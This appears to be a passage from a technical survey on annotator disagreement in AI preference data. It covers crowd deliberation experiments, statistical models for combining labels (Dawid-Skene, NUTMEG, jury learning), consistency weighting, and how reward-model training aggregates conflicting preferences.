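Crowd workers can improve each other's answers when the question has a correct one. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence implied that someone had lived in a particular place. Some of the rules were not obvious. For example, working in a city did not count as living there, but holding national office counted as living in the country.

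One sentence mentioned Bush and "his secretary of state" in connection with the United States. One worker argued that a man with a secretary of state must hold national office, so the rule applied. Another worker wrote that he had lived through that period and knew Bush had lived in the country. Both reached the right answer, but only the first gave a reason based on the sentence and the rules.

Some workers only answered the questions. Others also had to justify each answer, then read an argument for the opposite answer and decide whether to change their minds. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) went further by pairing workers who disagreed and letting them argue in a live chat. It used a similar set of sentences and a word game with seven to ten possible answers per question.

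| Study and task | What workers did | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drapeau and colleagues, sentences | Answered only | 59% |
| | Answered and wrote a justification | 66% |
| | Then read an opposing argument and reconsidered | 71% |
| Chen and colleagues, sentences | Read an opposing argument and reconsidered | Up 6.8 points |
| | Discussed the answer with someone who disagreed | Up 16.7 points |
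| Chen and colleagues, word game | Discussed the answer with someone who disagreed | From 66.7% to 98.8% |

In the first study, more than half of the 12-point gain appeared before workers saw anyone else's argument. Having to write a justification may have made them apply the rules more carefully. Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that less careful workers had dropped out of the more demanding version, although dropout rates did not differ significantly.

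Drapeau and colleagues selected 20 difficult sentences in which the person had lived in the place, so "yes" was always correct. Anything that made workers more willing to say yes would have looked like better judgement. Chen and colleagues drew most of their sentences from the same set. The word game is better evidence on this point because its correct answer varied, but only 12 workers took part, and they earned a bonus for ending a discussion with the right answer.

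Argument improved accuracy most where majority voting had failed. When Drapeau and colleagues simply asked more workers the same questions, the majority answer stopped changing after three or four workers, and its accuracy never exceeded 65%. Their full procedure reached 84% on the same budget, partly by selecting workers who wrote more complex justifications. Argument allowed a worker who understood the rule to persuade others who would have outvoted her.

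But people don't reliably recognise good arguments. In an early version of the system, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good argument. The researchers' own, better-written arguments changed 46% of answers, compared with 20% for other workers' arguments, but the share of those changes that ended in the right answer was no different.

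Showing workers arguments for both answers before they made their first choice didn't help either. Developers who attach a list of points for and against to each pair of responses may therefore see no benefit. An annotator may need to commit to an answer before a counterargument makes her re-examine it.

Chen and colleagues also read the chat transcripts to find out why workers changed their minds. In the sentence task, they attributed 79% of changes to a convincing argument, 18% to a better understanding of the rules and 3% to agreement about what a concept meant. In the word game, the shares were 55%, 17% and 28%. The workers seem to have been responding to reasons, but we can't tell from a transcript whether a worker was convinced or agreed just to finish the job.

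### When a group talks itself out of the right answer

The effects of discussion can be uneven, as the chess sessions show. In each of 107 sessions, a group of two to five players worked on three puzzles. For each puzzle, every player chose one of five moves alone, discussed the puzzle with the group, and chose again. Zhu and colleagues scored each choice with a chess engine, giving 1 for the best move, one half for the second best, one third for the third, and so on.

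The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552. It went up in 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and went down in 114, more than a third. Nobody reconsidered the puzzles without discussing them, so some of the average improvement may have come from reconsidering them rather than from the discussion.

In 52 discussions, the best move started as a minority choice and ended as the most popular one. In another 60, at least one player had chosen the best move at first, but the group's most popular choice moved away from it. The average change was positive because the gains were more than twice as large as the losses.

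More agreement after a discussion was only weak evidence that the group had improved. Among the discussions after which more players chose the most popular move, the score rose in 143 and fell in 102. Researchers can use a chess engine to tell these cases apart, but developers have no comparable check when annotators agree, after discussion, on which of two answers is more tactful.

### Why some disputes stay open

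In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had workers judge either whether a product review was sarcastic or whether a sentence stated that someone had lived or died in a place. They formed groups of three in which one worker disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion, each worker privately chose one of the two answers or marked the dispute "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved only if all three chose the same answer.

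In the 308 groups analysed, workers who had tried to resolve a disagreement could then attribute it to causes such as a vague definition or conflicting evidence in the text. If everyone in a group blamed a vague definition, the odds that the group had resolved the dispute were about a quarter of the odds when nobody did. Conflicting evidence had about the same effect. If everyone said that the answer depended on personal taste, the odds were about a ninth of those when nobody said so.

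The failure to agree may partly explain why workers called the questions subjective, since they gave these explanations after the discussion and had a reason to account for the failure that way. Groups can also settle questions that have no correct answer. The task made less difference than the researchers expected, and disputes over sarcasm were slightly easier to resolve than disputes over where someone had lived, although the difference was not statistically significant.

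The same causes of disagreement occur in preference labelling. A developer can clarify an ambiguous word such as "helpful", but annotators who understand the question the same way may still weigh warmth and completeness differently. If they can end the discussion only by agreeing, the label will hide that difference. An "irresolvable" option lets them record it.

### Deliberation on public questions

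Deliberative polls, which Fishkin and colleagues use for questions of public policy, are designed to meet more of the conditions for considered judgement. Participants answer a questionnaire, study and discuss the evidence, and then answer a second questionnaire.

A control group answers both questionnaires but does not take part in the deliberation. Suppose support for a policy rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group. The news or the first questionnaire could explain four points of the participants' increase, so the other eight are attributed to the deliberation. If, six months later, support has fallen to 56% among participants and stayed at 54% in the control group, most of the deliberation's effect was temporary.

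A researcher studying considered judgement needs each person's answers on both occasions as well as the group's average, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a language model called the Habermas Machine as the mediator. Participants wrote down their opinions on a political question. The model drafted a group statement and revised it after participants criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

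People can support a joint statement without changing their own views, because a statement can win broad support by leaving out what they disagree about. Movement towards a shared view is closer to what a reward model would need, but people could move because they understand the other side better or because they want to be agreeable.

Developers face similar questions about model behaviour, such as whether an assistant should joke about religion when a user asks it to. A developer could test how deliberation affects labels on such questions by randomly assigning annotators to repeat their comparisons, reflect on them alone, or discuss them with people who had chosen differently. All three groups would then label the pairs privately, and again a month later. The crowd experiments don't provide this evidence, because their workers judged sentences, reviews, word puzzles and chess moves. Quan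 studied preferences between responses but measured only agreement.

### Conformity, dominant speakers and polarisation

An annotator may change her answer because she is outnumbered. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) had three experts rate 43 suggested improvements to websites. Their kappa rose from 0.38 when they worked independently to 0.72 after a debate held to reach consensus, though the debate changed only nine labels. The experts might have corrected oversights or given way on close calls, and without a later private rating, both explanations fit the result equally well.

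As precautions, Schaekermann and colleagues had workers use pseudonyms, write instead of speaking, and submit their own revised answers before seeing each other's. The results don't suggest simple majority pressure, because groups split two against one were less likely to reach agreement than groups in which a dropout had left one against one. But the larger groups also had more people to bring into agreement. The researchers had offered a bonus when everyone in a group chose the correct expert answer, which gave workers a financial reason to be unanimous.

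*Dominant speakers* are a related concern. In the same study, groups were more likely to settle a dispute when one member wrote much more than another, perhaps because that member had the best explanation or wore the others down. The chess data are more reassuring. When a player disagreed with the most talkative member of the group, the odds of switching to that member's move were 3.8 times as high if it was the best move, and were also higher if the member gave more reasons. The member's share of the talking had no clear effect. But Zhu and colleagues did not control who spoke, and chess players can test a bad argument by working through the moves.

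Another problem is group polarisation, in which people who already lean the same way may become more extreme in their view after discussing it, because they hear mostly arguments for one side. If annotators who slightly prefer cautious refusals talk only to each other, they might all come to prefer refusals strongly, and their agreement would rise.

A partial remedy is to put people who disagree in the same discussion, as both Chen and colleagues and Schaekermann and colleagues did. Disagreement alone may not be enough, however. The chess groups gained more when their players' first moves differed more in quality, but not when the players chose a greater number of different moves. Schaekermann and colleagues also cite research by Kiesler and Sproull in which time limits reduced the number of arguments and polarised the discussion. A developer who shortens discussions to save money could therefore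 lose much of their benefit.

### The cost of discussion

In the sentence task, each discussion took a worker 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading an opposing argument and reconsidering. Workers had about eight discussions each, which took 29 minutes in total, while those in the other group reconsidered about 17 answers each in under four minutes. Discussion improved accuracy about two and a half times as much as reconsidering, but took more than seven times as long in total. Chen and colleagues note that workers spent much of the discussion time waiting for a partner to reply.

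A developer with a dataset of 40,000 comparisons could reserve discussion for pairs that divide annotators and have lasting consequences for users, such as those about medical advice. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), a group that disagrees about an item discusses it and then writes a guideline for similar cases. One discussion about whether "helpful" includes emotional support could then clarify thousands of later comparisons, provided that the guideline doesn't turn one group's preference into a rule for everyone.

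Written reasons may be a quicker substitute for discussion. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied two experts who had met weekly for six months to develop instructions for labelling tutoring sessions. The researchers took the first draft of those instructions, found cases on which language models disagreed, and asked experts to label some of them and explain why. A model then used the explanations to revise the draft. Models following the revised draft matched the two experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for models following the instructions developed in the meetings. The comparison still depended on the meetings, which had produced the agreed labels.

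### Language models as stand-ins for the group

Developers could avoid most of the cost by having language models hold the discussion. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested how closely such groups resemble human ones. The human groups had worked on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. For each of 100 human groups, Shao created a group of AI agents and gave each agent one participant's initial answer.

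The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people, but their consensus was unrelated to whether the group was right. In a follow-up check of 98 groups, based on submitted answers, the gap was 34 percentage points for models in chat mode and 44 points for models in reasoning mode. The comparison is difficult partly because consensus is hard to count among the people, about a fifth of whom never posted a message. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how Shao scored participation and final answers. The agents almost always spoke, but the gaps were the same when Shao compared groups with similar participation.

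Discussion can also lead models to abandon correct answers. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) used two models to identify types of delusion in transcripts. They disagreed on 31 of 122 transcripts. When a third model judged their reasoning on those cases, it scored 0.618 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When the models discussed the cases first, the score fell to 0.545. In one case, the model with the right label switched to the wrong one after the other model gave a longer argument for it, much as some of the crowd workers had done.

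Having one model play several annotators with different personas may not add much variety to the group's opinions. In preliminary work on the tutoring data, He and colleagues found that agreement between labels was more closely associated with the underlying model than with its expert persona.

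## Statistical models of annotator disagreement

Annotators rarely get to discuss or revisit their preference labels, so developers usually have to work with the original labels. Statistical models can combine these labels in many ways, and each rests on an assumption about why annotators disagree.

Suppose three annotators compare the same two responses and choose A, B and B. If the disagreement comes from error, one response is better and at least one annotator chose wrongly. If it comes from different viewpoints, all three labels may accurately record each annotator's preference. Both may also be present, as when one annotator misclicks and the other two hold different views. The same three labels fit all of these accounts, so much of what researchers infer from a model depends on which account its designers assumed.

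### Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote, the simplest way to treat disagreement as error, gives every annotator the same weight and keeps only the winning label. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, point out that this makes rankings of AI systems fragile. When a single vote decides an item's label, leaving out one annotator can change it, and a few changed labels can reverse the order of two systems with similar scores.

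Dawid and Skene's model, published in 1979, weights annotators by their estimated accuracy. Nobody knows the right labels at the outset, so the method estimates the labels and the accuracies together:

1. Guess the right label for each comparison, for example by majority vote.
2. Check each annotator's labels against the guesses to estimate how often she picks A when A is better, and how often she picks B when B is better.
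3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that A is better in each comparison.
4. Estimate the annotators' rates again from the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The calculation in the third step is:

P(A is better) = μ_A L_A / (μ_A L_A + μ_B L_B)

μ_A is the share of comparisons in which A is better, and L_A is the probability of seeing these particular labels if A is better. The model finds L_A by multiplying the annotators' individual probabilities together.

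Suppose responses A and B are equally likely to be better, and three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B, so a majority vote would pick B. If A is better, the first annotator is right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, the same labels have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 0.8.

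Estimating a separate rate for each label helps when annotators are strict or lenient. For example, a strict annotator might mark 95% of harmful responses as harmful, but also 40% of harmless ones. Her "harmful" label is weak evidence, because she is only about 2.4 times as likely to give it to a harmful response as to a harmless one. Her "harmless" label is much stronger evidence, because she is 12 times as likely to give it to a harmless response as to a harmful one.

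The method needs at least three annotators who label overlapping sets of items. With two annotators and two possible labels, the data give three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns (the share of items where A is better, and two rates for each annotator). Three annotators give seven proportions for seven unknowns. The method also assumes that most annotators are usually right, because it starts from a majority vote, and agreement alone cannot confirm that assumption.

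Bonagiri and colleagues use the same kind of model to score AI systems, but they keep the probabilities, whereas Dawid and Skene's method aims for a single label. If the three annotators above had been judging whether a response was correct, a 0.8 probability that it was correct would earn it 0.8 of a point. A system's score is the average over its responses. In their experiments, this method ranked systems more stably than majority vote when annotators varied in reliability or gave deliberately bad answers.

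However, their proof of stability assumes that the model is correct, and a stable ranking can still be wrong. One of their datasets, MT-Bench, contains 6,712 expert judgements of which of two responses is better, or whether they tie. The researchers converted these judgements into three levels of correctness, but a comparison of two poems may have no correct answer for the model to estimate.

### When the dissenter is right

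Because these models estimate accuracy from agreement with other annotators, they can rate the best annotator as the worst. Suppose five people label 100 comparisons about medication. In 80 of them, the better answer is obvious and everyone picks it. In the other 20, one answer reads well but leaves out a serious risk. Four annotators choose that answer every time, and the fifth, a pharmacist, chooses the one that mentions the risk.

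The pharmacist is right on all 100 comparisons and her colleagues are right on 80. But the majority vote matches her colleagues every time, so the first round of estimates puts their accuracy at 100% and hers at 80%. In the next round, her votes count for less than theirs on the 20 comparisons where only she is right. Repeating the steps never corrects the mistake. The earlier example worked because it started from the annotators' true accuracies.

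The formula also multiplies probabilities as if annotators made mistakes independently, which is wrong when they share habits. If the earlier example had seven more annotators, so that nine people with 60% accuracy chose B and one with 90% accuracy chose A, the formula would give a 19% probability that A is better. But if the nine always pick the longer response, they always give the same label, so their nine votes carry no more information than one, and the correct probability is 86%.

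Resnick and colleagues accept that Dawid and Skene's method can improve on a majority vote, but stress that its labels are only a proxy for the truth. A developer can estimate accuracy better by using comparisons whose correct answers have been verified, provided that some of these comparisons include an attractive wrong answer.

### Predicting what each annotator would choose

If annotators hold different views, no single label can represent them all. An *annotator-specific model* therefore predicts the label each annotator would give to a new item. Resnick and colleagues describe a design by Davani and colleagues (2022) in which all annotators share one part of the model and each has a separate output trained on that annotator's labels. The shared part might learn from everyone's labels to recognise a wordy answer, while one annotator's output learns to predict her dislike of wordiness.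 Davani and colleagues found that the combined predictions were at least as accurate as those of a model trained on majority votes. The model also tended to be less certain about items on which annotators disagreed.

*PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset of harm ratings discussed earlier, found that personalised predictions were significantly more accurate than predictions of a single consensus. This is good evidence that people differ in predictable ways, but it is not evidence that they would stand by their ratings, because the ratings of someone who always overlooks missing warnings are predictable too.

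A model of this kind needs a record of who gave each label, and enough labels from each person to learn their habits. For people with few or no labels, it has to rely on other information the developer has about them. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information helps. Ten people chose which actions they would prefer from a robot in 1,800 scenarios, and AI models predicted their choices with and without a profile of the person's background, personality and attitudes.

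Depending on the model, the best profile raised the average score by about 2 to 17 points out of 100. These gains overstate the benefit, because the researchers reported whichever of ten versions of the profile worked best for each person and model. Some versions lowered the score. For one participant, one model scored 46 with no profile, 26 with only that person's trust in robots, and 49 with the full profile.

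Even if a model predicts every annotator's labels well, a developer has to decide whose predicted labels should count. *Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes that decision explicit. The system draws a jury from the annotators it has learned to predict and outputs the jury's collective verdict. The developer can choose a jury that corrects for differences between the annotators and the wider population, or one that reflects a particular group's views.

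Suppose 80% of a dataset's annotators are men, and the model predicts that 40% of the men and 80% of the women would call a certain joke harmful. A jury of 12 drawn at random from the annotators would cast 5.8 votes for "harmful" on average, just short of half. A jury of six men and six women would cast 7.2, which is a majority. A developer who uses an ordinary majority vote also chooses the mix of voters when she hires annotators, though she may not notice.

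The predicted jurors vote without deliberating, so the word "jury" can be misleading. Each vote is the label that the model predicts an annotator would give under the original conditions. Changing the jury's makeup can represent the range of first reactions more fairly, but it doesn't make any of those reactions more considered.

Treating disagreement as a difference of viewpoint also affects how developers should test a finished model. Resnick and colleagues advise scoring it against each person's labels separately and averaging the scores. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a test set acceptable, and a classifier always answers "acceptable". It would score 60% by this method. Against the majority vote of three people it would score 65%, and against that of 25 people 85%, although each comment's label would still match the view of only 60% of people.

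Resnick and colleagues give the same advice for tasks with a right answer when obvious mistakes do more harm than borderline ones. If all mistakes are equally harmful, developers should test against verified answers where they can get them.

### Separating lasting views from slips

A model that treats every label as the annotator's viewpoint will also count accidental errors as viewpoints. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues proposed *disagreement deconvolution* to separate the two. It estimates each annotator's *primary label*, the answer they would give most often if they judged the same item many times.

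Resnick and colleagues explain that the method arranges the ratings in a table of people and items and looks for patterns across both. It uses those patterns to estimate each person's rating of each item, then treats the estimate as the person's real view and the label she gave as a noisy version of it.

The basic correction is easiest to see for a whole group. Suppose 66% of annotators choose response A, and people who judge a pair twice give the same answer 82% of the time. If everyone gives her primary label with the same probability, that probability must be 0.9, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Let x be the share of people whose primary label is A. Then:

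0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.66

The solution is x = 0.7. The group is therefore split 70/30, and slips made it look slightly more evenly divided.

Removing slips while keeping lasting disagreement changes how good a classifier appears to be. Suppose people's primary labels are unanimous on 60% of items and split 70/30 on the rest, and everyone gives her primary label 90% of the time. A classifier that always matches the majority's primary label would get these scores:

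| Labels used for scoring | Score |
|---|---|
| The majority's primary label | 100% |
| Each person's primary label | 88% |
| Each person's recorded label | 80% |

Scoring a classifier against majority votes hides the annotators who would reliably disagree with it. If it is scored against every individual label instead, annotators' mistakes count as its errors. Disagreement deconvolution aims to remove those mistakes while keeping the reliable disagreement, so a classifier that developers had tested only against majority votes will usually look worse.

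The correction requires an accurate estimate of how often people repeat their answers, which varies between items. In the kidney allocation study, people were much more consistent on easy pairs than on difficult ones. Suppose nobody has a lasting preference about a pair and 60% happen to choose A. If the developer applies the average figure of 0.9, she will wrongly conclude that 62.5% of people have A as their primary label.

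A primary label can also rest on a mistake, because people repeat some mistakes every time they judge an item.

### Separating noise from differences between groups

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to separate noise from real differences, so it needs no repeated labels. Ivey and colleagues assume that each group of annotators has one true label for each item, and that the groups' labels may differ. An annotator either gives her group's label or follows a habit unrelated to the item. They call the second case "spamming", even if she is making an honest mistake. The model uses the pattern of labels to estimate how often each annotator spams and what each group's label is.

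Suppose most members of one group call a comment offensive, and the only annotator from a second group calls it harmless. If she spams 10% of the time, picking either label at random, and otherwise gives her group's label, she departs from that label 5% of the time. She is then 19 times as likely to say "harmless" if her group considers the comment harmless as if it considers the comment offensive. If she spams 60% of the time, she is only 2.3 times as likely to say it, so her label is poor evidence of what her group thinks.

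Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data, where they knew the right answers. They simulated 150 annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three similar models became less accurate about the minority's labels. NUTMEG identified most labels correctly for both groups.

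NUTMEG also estimated each annotator's reliability more accurately. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that assumes one right label for everyone. Ivey and colleagues warn that developers who rely on such older models could mistake competent annotators who disagree as a group for poor ones.

The minority's labels were still harder to recover than the majority's, mainly because there were fewer of them. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items would have no minority label, so the model has to estimate the minority's view of those items from other items. NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was rare. In a real dataset, this could make ordinary noise look like a difference between cultures.

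The simulation favoured NUTMEG because its data followed the model's assumptions. Everyone in a group held the same view, and the model was given each annotator's group. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that views vary more within real groups, but they report that models trained on NUTMEG's labels also did better on real data that included annotators' demographics.

Within a group, NUTMEG still estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with the others. If the pharmacist and her four colleagues were in the same group, NUTMEG would treat her correct labels as spam.

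### What single labels leave open

These models need different data, and each leaves something unresolved when annotators judge every item only once:

| Model | Data it needs | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Several labels per item | A correct majority and a mistaken one |
| Dawid-Skene, STABLEVAL | Three or more annotators with overlapping items | A careful dissenter and a careless annotator |
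| Annotator-specific models, jury learning | Annotators' identities and many labels from each, plus backgrounds for choosing some juries | An unusual view of one item and a slip |
| Disagreement deconvolution | Annotators' identities, overlapping items and an estimate of how often people repeat their answers | A view on one item that breaks a person's usual pattern and a slip |
| NUTMEG | Each annotator's group and overlapping items within groups | An individual view within a group and noise |

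Single labels can reveal a lasting taste if there are enough of them from the same person. An annotator who picks the shorter response in 45 of 50 pairs almost certainly isn't choosing at random. But if she also objects to jokes about funerals, and only one pair contains such a joke, her label on that pair will look out of line with the rest, just as a misclick would. The only way to tell whether it was a misclick is to ask her again.

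None of these models help if a dataset has just one anonymous label per pair, because the developer can't tell which pairs would divide people or whether some annotators are more reliable than others.

### Giving consistent annotators more weight

A simpler approach is to repeat a few items and give more weight to people who answer them consistently. *RobotEQ 3.0* did this when averaging the AI models' scores across its ten participants. Each participant judged 20 scenarios twice, selecting one or more of five possible robot actions each time. A participant's weight was the share of the 100 decisions, one for each action in each scenario, that stayed the same.

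The weight does not correct for chance. Participants selected 2.24 of the five actions on average, and someone who selected actions at random at that rate would repeat about half of her decisions. If she selected a single action at random each time, she would repeat 68%, because most actions would go unselected both times. Someone who selected all five actions every time would get the highest possible weight. The weights affected only the average scores, so the study does not test whether they improve labels or a model trained on those labels.

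Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using consistency in reward modelling. Developers would multiply the training penalty for each annotator's labels by a measure of her reliability, so the reward model would receive a larger penalty for mispredicting a consistent annotator's labels than an inconsistent one's. They also suggest leaving out the least consistent annotators. The main evidence that this would make a difference is their finding that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms.

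### What "inconsistent" means in PluriHarms

No PluriHarms annotator rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not measure inconsistency directly. They used three language models to sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of her ratings within the theme by the variance they would expect in a random set of her ratings. If the ratio is close to 1, her ratings of related requests vary about as much as her ratings of unrelated ones, which they take as a sign that her preferences are weak or absent.

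But an annotator who reads carefully can also have a high ratio. Suppose a theme contains five requests about hurting animals, ranging from a question about pest control to a demand for graphic cruelty. One annotator rates them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, with a variance of 1,170. If a random set of her ratings has a variance of 1,200, her ratio is 0.98. A colleague who gives all five a 90 without reading them closely has a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent.

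Filtering also shifts average ratings by less than the paper's abstract suggests. The shift of over 13 points given there is the gap mentioned earlier between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves contributed equally to the overall average, dropping the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

Some of that gap could come from the ceiling on the scale, which makes annotators who give mostly high ratings look consistent. The variance of ratings between 90 and 100 is at most 25, compared with 625 for ratings between 30 and 80. Dividing by an annotator's overall variance does not remove the effect, because that variance also includes her low ratings of harmless requests.

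Ghafouri and colleagues report a strong negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm ratings, but they don't report checking for this ceiling effect. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that more careful people see more harm.

The 18.6% comes from the paper's simulation of small panels. For each request, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the request was harmful, using a rating of 50 as the cutoff. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

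The paper does not explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. If the simulation covered 150 requests, the 17 changes would be 11%, and the two counts together would be about 19%. The paper also does not compare these results with those from dropping half of the annotators at random, which would probably change some close verdicts too.

Weighting annotators by their overall consistency may miss most of the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues modelled the inconsistency ratios using annotators' demographics, politics, psychological traits and experience of toxic content, and found that these predicted very little. About half of the remaining variance came from differences between themes, and only 11% from lasting differences between annotators. A developer might therefore gain more by finding the themes that most people rate inconsistently and improving the questions about them than by searching for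 bad annotators.

Nobody has shown that weighting or filtering by this measure improves a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. PluriHarms is not well suited to answering it because its annotators rated users' requests instead of model responses, and were all based in the United States and worked in English.

A direct test would be to train one reward model on equally weighted labels and another on labels weighted by each annotator's consistency, then compare both models' predictions with judgements that annotators made with more time and better information. Testing against additional quick labels from the most consistent annotators would unfairly favour the weighted model, which would have learned mainly from those same people.

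## What reward models learn from contested and unstable labels

Developers usually train a reward model directly on preference labels, without first modelling the annotators. The reward model gives each response one score, even if the people who supplied the labels want opposite things. That score depends on how training combines their labels and on how much of the disagreement is random.

### One score for people who disagree

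*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example, because the model receives two responses and a label but no record of who chose between them. Other examples are the criterion the annotator had in mind, the day of the week and a lapse of attention.

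They proved that, under hidden context, standard training ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that annotators are equally likely to compare any two responses, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The last column gives the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, with A's score set to 0.

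| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A beats each rival by a majority, but B gets the highest score. The reward model would predict from these scores that 63% of annotators choose B over A, when only 45% do.

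B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of annotators rank A last. But the developer did not choose it deliberately, and the result depends on which other responses are in the data and how often each pair is compared. With the same preferences, A would score higher than B if C, which is nobody's first choice, were left out, or if annotators compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs.

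Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant that could mention Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users with low incomes, and −1 point to each of the others, who have to read past it. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

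Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Standard training does recover it if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, but it can fail when some responses divide people more than others.

Borda count can also reward dishonest labels. If the 55% who favour A pretended to rank the responses A, C, B, then B's average win rate would fall to 0.45 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would rank first. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might, and their labels could be perfectly consistent without reflecting what they think.

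The theorem applies equally to one annotator who wavers between the two rankings in the same proportions.

### Other rules and what they give up

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge and colleagues, 2024) tests reward modelling against two conditions from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking matches the majority's choice on every pair, the reward model produces that ranking. The example above fails the second condition because the majority ranking is A, B, C, but the scores rank B first.

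With unrestricted scores, standard training meets the first condition. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who would choose B over some third response would also choose A over it, so A's average win rate must be higher. Ge and colleagues studied a more limited reward model, which calculates each score as a weighted sum of fixed features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents their theorem that such models can fail both conditions under a broad class of training penalties, including the Bradley-Terry one.

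Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* how a reward model can fail to preserve a unanimous preference. Suppose each response has two features, and the only annotator gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01). Their values to her are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so she slightly prefers c to b. The reward model also has two weights, but their overall size is limited. Most of the training loss depends on separating a from the other two responses, so training puts nearly all the weight on the first feature. The model then gives c a score of about −0.01 and ranks it below b, contrary to the annotator's preference.

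Disagreement between annotators can limit the weights in a similar way, because large scores lead to large penalties on pairs that people dispute. A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that polynomials of any fixed degree, and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, can still fail to reflect unanimous preferences.

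These proofs construct datasets in which the failure occurs but don't show how often it happens in practice. Unanimity is rare among many annotators, so Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when a developer uses a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters.

Ge and colleagues adapted a voting rule to meet both conditions, Pareto optimality and majority consistency, for limited reward models, but developers would have to give up the usual training method of minimising a penalty. Hollender and Kraiczy keep that method and change the data. They recover Pareto optimality for weighted-sum rewards in an idealised setting where comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. Even there, majority consistency can still fail.

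A *max-min objective* picks the response whose lowest group score is highest. If first, second and third places are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, it picks B in the example, because B gives both groups at least 1 point. But it can leave most people much worse off. Suppose 95% of users score response X at 10 and Y at 4, while the other 5% score X at 3 and Y at 4. Max-min picks Y, which is six points worse than X for each person in the large group and one point better for each person in the small group.

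The developer must also know which group each annotator belongs to and decide how to compare the groups' scores. Preference labels can't determine how to compare them, because adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but may change which group counts as the worst off.

Developers can also avoid giving each response a single score. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, a model predicts how often one response would beat another, and the developer looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half the time against any alternative. Hollender and Kraiczy note that this matches an older voting rule, Fishburn's maximal lotteries. In the example, this rule always picks A.

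If three equal groups rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The method would then use each response a third of the time. It respects majorities, but users may get different answers by chance, and it doesn't score how good an answer is. In the original example, 45% of people would always get the answer they like least.

All of these rules take the labels as given, and no rule for combining recorded labels can correct for what annotators overlooked. Suppose 11 of the 55 percentage points that favour A come from people who haven't noticed that it omits a warning, and who would adopt the other group's ranking if told. On reflection, B would then beat A by 56% to 44%, and Nash learning would pick B.

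### Decisive scores on pairs that divide people

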